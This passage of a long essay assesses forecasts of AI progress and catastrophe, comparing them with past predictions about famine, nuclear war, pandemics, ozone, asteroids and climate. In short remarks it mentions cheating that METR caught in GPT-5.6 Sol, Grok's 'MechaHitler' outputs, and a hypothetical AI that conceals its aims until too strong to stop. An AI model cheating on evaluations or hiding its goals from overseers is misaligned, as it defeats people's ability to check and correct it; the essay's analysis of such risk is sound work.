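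The model behind the dates drew heavier criticism. It gave weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years. A small change in the 10% moves that date by years, and a short record can't determine it precisely. METR found that an ordinary exponential curve, with a constant doubling time, fitted its data up to March 2025 well.

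In August 2025 a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the scenario's published graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The forecasters now say they drew that curve incorrectly. Progress was at 66% of the pace of the original curve but 104% of the pace of a corrected one. The correction is reasonable, but readers in 2025 saw the original curve, and a forecast earns less credit if the forecasters correct it after seeing the results.

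The scenario also lists signs to look for by the end of 2026. One is AI speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.9. In November, a heavily redacted METR study estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, so this prediction now looks close to schedule. Another is an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, meaning that AI can complete tasks that take people that long with 80% success. If METR's latest figure of one week is for 80% success, AI is about six months behind the scenario at the current doubling rate. If it is for 50% success, the gap is more than a year.

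FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had contributed a slower forecast to the original project, was impressed by the scenario's non-numerical predictions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) points out that Claude Mythos Preview became a formidable hacker as a by-product of learning to code, as the scenario's AI does, and that Anthropic restricted access to it. Other matches are looser. For example, the scenario has the government push safety-minded individuals out of the leading lab, and FutureSearch compares this to the Pentagon blacklisting a whole company. China had been much less prominent than in the scenario, where it plays a major role. Any long enough scenario will match some real events, and FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details were right. It moved its own forecast for when AI will outperform the best human programmers from 2032 to 2031.

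Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has been tested for longer. He posted it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and described companies pouring money into chatbots and useful AI assistants arriving by 2026. That was a good forecast, though people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had found it plausible at the time. He underestimated the pace of progress on at least one point. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most of its human opponents in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to transform politics and has since acknowledged that it has been less effective than he feared. A forecast of catastrophe has to predict both what the technology will do and how society will react to it, and he did better on the technology.

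### Seventy years of predictions

Early AI researchers made the opposite mistake from the tournament's forecasters and expected progress too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 40 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

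Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, cite their finding that such predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. Müller and Bostrom's own survey of 2012–13 fits the pattern fairly well. Its median respondent gave even odds that machines would do most jobs as well as a typical person by 2040. In 2026 LEAP's median expert, assuming that AGI arrives this century, expected it in 2050, which is 24 years away. The similar intervals are a reason to suspect that forecasters answer out of habit, but they could still be right. LEAP's definition of AGI is also more demanding than the earlier survey's definition of human-level AI.

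Some forecasts now look too cautious rather than overconfident. At a 2006 conference for the field's 50th anniversary, 41% of those who voted said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. The 50 years don't end until 2056, so these answers could still prove right.

The direction of the errors has changed over time. Predictions from the 1950s and 1960s were much too early. Those from 2006 were probably too late, and the tournament's from 2022 certainly were. Since 2025 the errors have gone both ways. The expert panel has underestimated progress on mathematics and task length, while *AI 2027* overestimated it on most measures, and some company leaders overestimated it even more. Elon Musk, for example, predicted that AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025, as quoted in *The Longitudinal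 Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Discounting every prediction about AI because of the errors of the 1960s would have worked badly in 2022, and assuming that experts are always too slow because they were in 2022 might work badly next.

### AI forecasters

AI systems have also become better at forecasting. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, draws some of its questions from data series such as share prices and others from prediction markets. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had scores it couldn't statistically distinguish from those of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. In an earlier LEAP survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on this test by 2028. A tie doesn't fulfill that forecast, but AI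 looks likely to fulfill it early.

The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and extrapolates from them, a weakness it acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that those superforecasters worked largely alone, and that teams forecast better. The company has a commercial interest, but the point is sound. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price they saw. Those forecasters include the superforecasters' median, so the result weakens the case for superforecasters as well as for AI systems.

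In a separate contest in the spring of 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) avoided the problem of an old human baseline by comparing a team of its best bots with ten professionals on 99 new questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points, too little to rule out luck and down from 20 points a year earlier. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

All of these questions resolve within weeks or months, so they leave the distant catastrophes that AI models also forecast untested.

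### What faster progress implies for risk

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress should, by their own reasoning, raise their estimates of the risk. The LEAP experts' median estimates of the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepted both figures and thought slow and rapid progress equally likely would put the risk at 6%. They would raise it to 10% if the events of 2026 convinced them that progress will be rapid.

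A forecaster whose 10% estimate already assumes rapid progress has no reason to raise it on further news of rapid progress. To reach 30%, or to fall to 1%, they would have to change their mind about how such systems behave or how well people control them. The superforecasters of 2022, for example, gave a median of only 1% for extinction by 2100, even assuming AGI by 2070. Their errors about how fast AI would improve don't show that they were wrong about what it would do.

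Faster progress leaves less time to fix dangerous faults, but it could also speed up safety research, since AI can help with it. Which effect is larger depends on whether people can check the results of that research.

Forecasts of AI capability don't directly predict whether the systems will be safe, and few forecasts of their behavior can be scored. *AI 2027* did predict that by late 2025 released models would no longer produce unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The forecasters couldn't decide whether Grok's "MechaHitler" episode had refuted this, because users had provoked some of what Grok wrote. The cheating that METR caught in GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to what worries people than the length of the tasks the model can do, but the LEAP panel's question covered only task length.

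## Earlier predictions of catastrophe and how they turned out

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Ehrlich was wrong and the chemists were right. Sceptics and believers in the debate over AI can each make warnings in general look foolish or wise by mentioning only the case that suits them.

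A fairer list needs a rule that people can apply without knowing how a forecast turned out, such as requiring a named forecaster, a stated outcome and a date. This rule excludes the English economist Thomas Malthus, who appears on many lists of failed prophets. In 1798 he argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years while food production grows only by a fixed amount in the same time, so that after 225 years, in 2023, the ratio of people to food would be 512 to 10. Malthus never expected this gap to open, because he thought hunger, disease or fewer births would hold the population down, and he gave no date for a disaster.

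The rule can't make a list representative, because people remember forecasts that were spectacularly wrong or right and forget the rest. The share of failures among famous cases is therefore not a base rate. The cases are more useful for finding out why forecasts went wrong and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

### Population and resources

In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Mora and Amiot, calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the margin of error was about five and a half years either way.

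Slightly simplified, their curve was

population = *C* / (*T* − *t*),

where *t* is the year, *T* is doomsday and *C* is a constant. The population doubles whenever the time left halves, so the doubling time is always half the time remaining. That was about 33 years in 1960 and would have been about five in 2016. The formula held until the 1990s, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. One of the checks that Stuart Umpleby lists, from 1987, has the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Then growth slowed as people had fewer children, and the population is now about 8.3 billion.

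Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that von Foerster's 1960 paper described a trend he expected social, biological or ecological limits to rein in. The curve had fitted two millennia of population data, and it held up against about 30 years of new data before it failed. A good fit while a trend is rising can't show when the trend will bend, which is a reason for caution about any curve of AI ability that reaches infinity on a definite date.

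Ehrlich meant it literally when he forecast in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He wrote that the famines would come whatever emergency programs people started, so the response to his warning can't excuse the forecast's failure. Famines did kill millions of people that decade, but not hundreds of millions. New varieties of wheat and rice, along with fertilizer and irrigation, raised harvests faster than the population grew.

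Population growth was much easier to predict. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000, when the actual population was about 6.1 billion. Ehrlich was right that the population would grow quickly, but he misjudged how farmers, scientists and governments would respond. His mistake could also have done serious harm. Demsas (2026) recounts in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that Ehrlich wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to support coercive sterilization in India.

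### The Simon-Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would make resources cheaper, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and took $200 worth of each, $1,000 in all. If the same quantities cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but the total price of the metals fell by about 58% after inflation, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

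*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) tested whether the bet proves that resources aren't running short, as many people have assumed, by repeating it on paper for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%, and 59.5% of bets lasting 25 years. The decade he actually bet on was one of the 15 worst for his side.

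These results show that Simon was lucky in his decade, but they are weaker evidence for Ehrlich than 99 independent bets would be, because two bets that start a year apart share nine of their ten years. The whole record contains fewer than eleven separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier study of the 20th century, in which Simon would have won five of the ten decades by large margins, as well as a bet on the whole century. Their own data end in 2008, near the top of a boom in metal prices.

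Metal prices are also a poor measure of what Ehrlich had predicted in 1968. Prices can rise because a cartel restricts supply or because a growing economy needs more copper, and neither means that people are starving. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed bets on other measures, including farmland per person, which Simon declined. *Truth Serum* quotes an analysis in which they win the farmland bet simply because the population grew. But food per person rose while farmland per person fell, so winning that bet would not have shown that Ehrlich's 1968 prediction was right.

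*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to judge. It used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution, built by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the model's standard run, growth continues into the 21st century, then industrial output and food production fall, and population follows. The book also included a table of how long known reserves of resources such as oil and gold would last if consumption kept growing and nobody found more. Critics often treat the dates from that table as predictions that oil and gold would run out before 2000.

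Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared the model with 30 years of data in 2008 and found that the standard run fitted well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, a Dutch sustainability researcher, found the best fit with two other scenarios, one ending in collapse and the other in a much milder decline. The two had barely diverged by then, so the data couldn't show which was right. As with von Foerster's formula, a model can be accurate about growth for decades before anyone can tell whether it is right about collapse.

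### Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism

In December 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that unless countries agreed to stop nuclear tests, some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. He called this "not a risk but a certainty". In the same speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he acknowledged that an agreement would also carry some risk. The political scientist John Mueller gives Snow's prediction as an example of the nuclear age's unfulfilled fears, but leaves out the condition about stopping tests.

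In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Snow might have counted this as the agreement he wanted, since he had asked for a test ban only as a first step. Yet the arms race continued, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. His forecast either failed or never applied, depending on how complete a ban he had in mind.

His reasoning was faulty in either case. He thought it a statistical truth that if enough states made enough bombs, some would go off. For a constant yearly risk *f*, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is

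1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ,

and this does approach 100% if *n* is large enough. But a risk of 1% a year adds up to only about 10% in a decade. To be 99% sure of an explosion within ten years, Snow would have needed a risk of 37% every year, and he gave no reason to think it was that high.

After the attacks of September 2001, the main fear was nuclear terrorism. In 2004 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not if governments stayed on their current path. Scouras's *Framing the Questions* lists other estimates from those years. William Perry, a former defense secretary, gave even odds within a decade, and the physicist David Albright gave less than 1%. Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, put the risk to an American or European city at 10–20% a year.

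No such attack has occurred. Allison's forecast of just over 50% gets a Brier score a little above 0.25, and Albright's gets almost zero. But Allison's forecast also left nearly a 50% chance of a decade without an attack. Garwin's forecast has fared worse over time. The chance of no attack in the 19 years from 2007 to 2026 would be about 14% if the risk were 10% a year, and about 1% if it were 20%. This record is considerable evidence against the top of his range, although security may have improved after he spoke.

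In the winter of 2004–05, Senator Richard Lugar, who had co-founded a program to secure Soviet weapons, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts and got 85 replies. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported these estimates for the next ten years:

| Event within ten years | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack anywhere in the world | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 20% | 32.6% |
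| Major chemical terrorist attack | 15% | 30.5% |
| "Dirty bomb" that affects much of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

The 29% that people usually quote is the mean, which a few very high answers pulled up. Four of the 79 people who answered the question about nuclear attack put the chance at 100%. People have also changed what the number means when repeating it, as they did with Amodei's 25%. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a research laboratory that traced later uses of the survey, quotes a paper that gives 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States.

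No nuclear or dirty bomb attack occurred between the survey and 2015, and no biological attack killed large numbers of people. Chemical weapons killed many people in Syria in 2013, but the survey was about attacks by terrorists, and most governments and investigators blamed the Syrian state. A decade without an attack is weak evidence against a 20% forecast, because that forecast implies an 80% chance of no attack. A blogger at Arms Control Wonk (2009) joked that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid, but that would be true only if the experts had said the attacks were likely.

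Lugar's question about how many more countries would have nuclear weapons in 20 years gives much clearer evidence. The median answer was six. By 2025 the number was one (North Korea), or zero for anyone who thought North Korea already had a bomb in 2005. Of the 63 experts who answered, 60 had predicted at least two. Nearly all the errors were overestimates, which is hard to attribute to bad luck.

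The choice of experts may have contributed to this. Lugar picked people whose opinions he valued. Most of them worked on weapons proliferation or national security, and none thought their country was spending too much on the problem. Surveys of people who work on AI safety have a similar weakness. But some of Lugar's experts presumably gave high numbers because they underestimated how much governments would do.

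### Pandemics and the Rees-Pinker bet

In 2017 the British astronomer Martin Rees bet Steven Pinker $400 that one incident of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. "Bioerror" means an accident, such as a germ escaping from a laboratory. The winner would choose a charity to receive the money. Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID* quotes Rees as saying that he fervently hoped to lose.

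COVID-19 met the bet's threshold. It killed well over a million people in the first half of 2021 alone, and the terms allowed a six-month period starting on the last day of 2020. Rees won if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker won if it spread from wild animals to people, but scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin. UnHerd reported in 2021 that the bet was unsettled after its deadline. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, expected Rees to pay but thought that would be the wrong result.

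Two careful people specified an outcome, a number and a date for their bet, and still couldn't settle it when the event came. A forecast that AI will cause a disaster could be just as hard to settle, for example if an AI system gave some help to a person who released a virus.

Other people had warned of a pandemic without saying where it would come from. At a security conference in 2017, Bill Gates said epidemiologists saw a "reasonable probability" that, within 10 to 15 years, a fast-moving outbreak would kill more than 30 million people in under a year. COVID-19 arrived within three years. The World Health Organization estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, so Gates was right about the kind of event but, so far, too pessimistic about its size.

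Epidemiologists could work from a base rate of four influenza pandemics in the previous hundred years (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009). At that rate, the chance of at least one in any 12-year period is about 39%. Predicting another pandemic therefore took much less foresight than predicting something that had never happened.

### Warnings that people acted on

In 1974, Molina and Rowland published their theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. They expected the damage to build up over decades and gave no single date, so the case only partly fits the rule for choosing forecasts.

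Scientists had trouble estimating how much ozone CFCs would destroy. In 1979 the American National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of about 16% of the world's ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. A year later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", because the models didn't include the chemical reactions that take place on cloud particles in the polar cold. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of CFCs, and later to end it. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. NASA scientists have calculated that without these cuts, two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

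The year-2000 computer bug was expected to cause failures on a known date, because many programs stored years as two digits and would read "00" as 1900. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a resulting global recession at 70%. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on the day. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had never been serious.

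Some programs that nobody had repaired did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But Italy, Russia and other countries that had prepared much less also had few problems. The comparison is imperfect, because these countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already corrected. It still suggests that the chance of a recession would have been much lower than 70% even with fewer repairs, because people could have fixed many of the faults as they appeared.

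### False alarms and prevented disasters

If nothing happens after a warning, the danger may have been imaginary, or people may have averted it. How much a quiet outcome reveals depends on how effective the response was. Suppose an observer gives a danger a 50% chance of being real, and a real danger would certainly strike unless someone stopped it. If the response would stop a real danger 90% of the time, the probability that it was real after a quiet outcome is

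(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

The observer has learned almost nothing. If the response would have worked only 10% of the time, the same formula gives a 9% chance that the danger was real. The observer therefore needs evidence other than everyone's survival to judge how likely the response was to work.

Timing sometimes shows whether a precaution prevented a predicted catastrophe. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and David Mathews, the American health secretary, warned of projections that it would kill a million Americans that year. No pandemic came. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but it began in October, months after the virus had stopped spreading, so the vaccine can't be the reason. Mathews's warning was a false alarm, although officials couldn't have known this when they ordered the vaccine.

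Scientists could measure each step of ozone depletion. They found chlorine in the stratosphere, saw ozone disappear where chlorine was active, and watched chlorine decline after the ban. The year-2000 bug allowed a rough comparison between places that had prepared and places that hadn't.

Decades without nuclear war can't show whether deterrence was reliable or the world was lucky. Even people who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 disagreed widely about the risk. Kennedy put the odds of war as high as even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy, as Scouras notes, later put the chance of nuclear war at no more than one in a hundred. Neither man knew about a Soviet submarine captain who reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo before another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

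AI could resemble either ozone or nuclear war in this respect. Developers can test a model with and without a safeguard and count how often it misbehaves, which is like measuring chlorine in the ozone case. They can't make that comparison for a safeguard against systems that don't exist yet, or for a global treaty.

The table sets out the main cases.

| Forecast | Horizon | Stated probability | Outcome | Did action intervene? |
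|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, 1960: infinite population | 66 years | none; conditional on past growth | no; growth slowed | mostly not in response |
| Snow, 1960: nuclear bombs go off | 10 years | certain without a test agreement | no | partly; 1963 treaty |
| Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions starve | to end of 1970s | stated as fact | millions died | yes; better crops and food aid |
| Molina and Rowland, 1974: CFCs damage ozone | decades | none | yes; now recovering | yes; CFC ban |
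| Mathews, 1976: flu kills a million Americans | under a year | none | no | yes, but too late to matter |
| Ehrlich, 1980: five metals cost more | 10 years | none; a bet | no | no |
| Yardeni, late 1990s: computer bug causes recession | 1–2 years | 70% | no | yes; repairs |
| Allison, 2004: nuclear terrorism in America | 10 years | over 50% | no | some; effect unknown |
| Lugar's experts, 2005: nuclear attack | 10 years | 20% (median) | no | some; effect unknown |
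| Rees, 2017: a million casualties from bioterror or bioerror | to end of 2020, plus six months | none; a bet | COVID-19; cause disputed | not before the event |
| Gates, 2017: pandemic kills over 30 million in a year | 10–15 years | "reasonable" | partly; about 15 million in two years | too little |

### Research on long-range accuracy

To measure how accurate long-range forecasts usually are, researchers need many forecasts collected before the outcomes are known, rather than famous cases. Very few have had the patience to collect them. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported on the best-known collection. Experts forecasting in their own fields were hardly better than experts from other fields, and they struggled to beat simple extrapolation from base rates. Nearly all the questions covered five years or less, though people often cite the book as proof that long-range forecasting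 is futile.

Tetlock had also asked a few questions about the next 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 researchers could score all of those. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked small groups which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 also which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored the answers:

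| Subject | Experts' average Brier score | Others' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts did better than both the other participants and a formula that used the true base rates. Their advantage didn't come just from predicting proliferation more often, since when they gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting the bomb, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and errors grew with the length of the forecast more than twice as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

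One possible explanation, from *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), is that a well-informed outsider will miss important technical details of building a bomb, while anyone who reads the news can follow a border dispute. Forecasting AI catastrophe requires both technical and political judgment. Experts may have an advantage in judging what future systems can do, but much less of one in judging how companies, governments and armies will react.

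The study is small, with 34 participants in 1997, of whom 11 were experts on nuclear weapons. They spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to write zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these faults and say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Skill at predicting which of 21 likely candidates will acquire nuclear weapons may not carry over to predicting something that has never happened.

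The participants in 1997 also estimated the chance of nuclear war within 25 years. The experts' average was 11% and the others' was 18%. There was no war, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out in the first ten years, their Brier score would have been worse, 0.85 against 0.73. For this reason Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different measure for catastrophes, the logarithmic score, which is −ln(*f*) when an event with forecast probability *f* happens. If a catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who said 1% and one who said 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, so this measure penalizes the second forecaster more for the extra confidence.

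Reviews of 20th-century futurists have reached conflicting conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the research group Arb to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He concluded in 2022 that the record of futurists looked "fine", since they had been right often enough to make the effort worthwhile. The programmer Dan Luu graded a different group that year, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found that most of their predictions had failed. He also thought the grading of the science-fiction writers was too generous.

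The reviewers graded different futurists, and the scores also depend heavily on how a grader treats vague or easy predictions. Open Philanthropy warns that imprecise wording is an especially common problem in long-range forecasts. None of the futurists routinely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. The two reviews therefore can't show whether to trust a careful forecast that gives a distant event a 10% chance.

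### What past failures imply for AI

Many people dismiss AI risk because earlier predictions of doom failed. Those failures are a good reason to start from a low probability. Forecasters as able as Ehrlich, Snow and Lugar's experts overestimated dangers in or close to their own fields, so an expert's alarm is not enough to make a catastrophe likely. Someone who knows nothing else about a new prediction of disaster should expect it to fail.

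The failure of earlier predictions of catastrophe doesn't refute predictions of AI catastrophe. Ehrlich was wrong about famine because harvests grew, which has no bearing on whether people can control AI. The same reasoning would have led people to dismiss the ozone hole in 1985 and the next pandemic in 2019. Any past prediction of human extinction that people can look back on must have failed, because no one would be left to look back on a correct one.

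The confidence of the failed forecasts also matters. If ten people each give a 10% chance to a different one of ten independent catastrophes, the chance that none happens is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so ten failures would be unremarkable. If each had said 90%, the chance of ten failures would be one in ten billion. Ehrlich wrote as if catastrophe were certain, and Snow wrote as if it were certain without a test agreement. Their failures are a much better argument against Yudkowsky and Soares, who are almost certain of disaster, than against Hubinger's "greater than" 10%.

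Failed predictions are more informative when they share a cause. Ehrlich and, on one reading, Snow underestimated how people would respond. Farmers planted better crops, couples had fewer children and governments signed treaties. These responses took years, and people could see the problem and correct their mistakes along the way. If AI becomes dangerous gradually and visibly, the failed predictions are a good reason to expect people to cope. They are much less reassuring about a system that conceals its aims until it is too strong to stop, because such a system could obstruct efforts to solve the problem in a way that famine and ozone loss could not.

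## Catastrophe estimates based on physical models

Astronomers and physicists have also estimated the chances of disasters nobody had ever seen, but they could calculate much of the answer from laws already tested. Some of these estimates have proved very accurate. They show what a forecast of catastrophe needs before anyone can trust its exact number.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid about 60 meters wide, big enough to cause severe local damage. Astronomers soon calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the estimated chance of an impact rose from 2.3% to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% after another night of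 observations, and 0.004% by the end of the month.

In *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), the European Space Agency (ESA), whose own figure peaked at 2.8%, described this rise and fall as a familiar pattern. A few weeks of observations can't fix an orbit exactly, so astronomers calculate the region where the asteroid could be on the day of the possible impact. The chance of an impact is roughly the share of that region that Earth fills.

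To simplify, suppose the region is a line and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it. Earth is about 12,700 km across.

1. If the line is 1.27 million km long, the chance of an impact is 1%.
2. New observations shorten the line to 420,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%.
3. More observations shorten it to 100,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance is now almost 13%. If Earth is off the line, the chance is zero.

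Richard Moissl, who heads ESA's planetary defence office, said in a CBS News report that the probability had gone up even though nothing had truly changed. The asteroid's path was the same, but the higher figure was still bad news because the new observations could have ruled out an impact and hadn't. When the probability was 3%, astronomers should have expected it to fall to zero about 97 times in 100.

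The estimated chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon also rose before it fell. It was 0.8% in February 2025 and 4.3% after the last observations that spring, when the asteroid became too faint for ground-based telescopes. The James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026, and NASA (2026) then ruled out a lunar impact. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 km above the Moon's surface.

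*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to check the 4% estimate of a lunar impact. Measured along the line that determines whether the asteroid hits the Moon, the 2025 observations put it 269,000 km from Earth, give or take 23,000. It would hit the Moon only between 257,870 and 260,500 km, and about 4% of a bell curve with that center and spread lies in that range. The Webb observations moved the estimate to 280,610 km, give or take 720, so the distance to the nearest edge of the impact range is now about 28 times the margin of error.

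A miss alone would be weak evidence of whether 4% was a good estimate. The asteroid's position is better evidence, because Webb found it only half a margin of error from the position predicted from its earlier calculated orbit. In *2024 YR4*, Deen and Lam (2026) found what may be the same asteroid in survey images from 2016. Those images imply that it will pass 22,001 km from the Moon's center, while de Wit and colleagues calculated 22,900 km, give or take 800.

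### Climate projections since 1970

Climate projections have taken much longer to test. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with temperatures observed up to 2017. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error, four were too high, and three were too low.

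A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modelers assumed. A physicist has no special ability to predict economic growth or a treaty on spray cans, so Hausfather and colleagues tested the physics separately. They used *forcing*, the change in Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences, which scientists measure in watts per square meter. For each projection, and for the real world, they calculated

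implied sensitivity = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing),

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is the warming that a doubling would bring about, on a timescale of decades. By this measure 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations.

The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988. His middle scenario had about 54% more warming than occurred, and critics have often cited it as a failure. Part of the excess arose because forcing, the change in Earth's energy balance that drives warming, grew 27% faster in the scenario than in reality. For a given amount of forcing, his model produced about a fifth too much warming (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the margin of error.

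The separation also shows that some projections were right by luck. Several models from the 1970s warmed too readily because they left out the time the oceans take to heat up. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two errors roughly canceled, so the projected temperatures were accurate.

On average, the projections were much more accurate than a forecast of no change, which individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat on short-range questions. That is strong evidence for the physics of warming but not evidence about catastrophe, because average temperature leads to famine or war only through several further steps that depend on what people do.

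AI forecasters can copy part of this method. The LEAP panel gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress, so those estimates didn't depend on predicting the pace of progress, much as climate projections for a given emissions path don't depend on predicting emissions. But nobody has measured how the danger changes with capability, so the panel's estimates can't be checked against anything like the implied sensitivity.

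### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

According to *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the physicist Edward Teller suggested at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, which would release energy. If the reaction spread, the first test would kill everyone.

Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". Nautilus reports that he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Before the first test in July 1945, the physicists satisfied themselves that the atmosphere would not ignite, and a year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote out the full argument.

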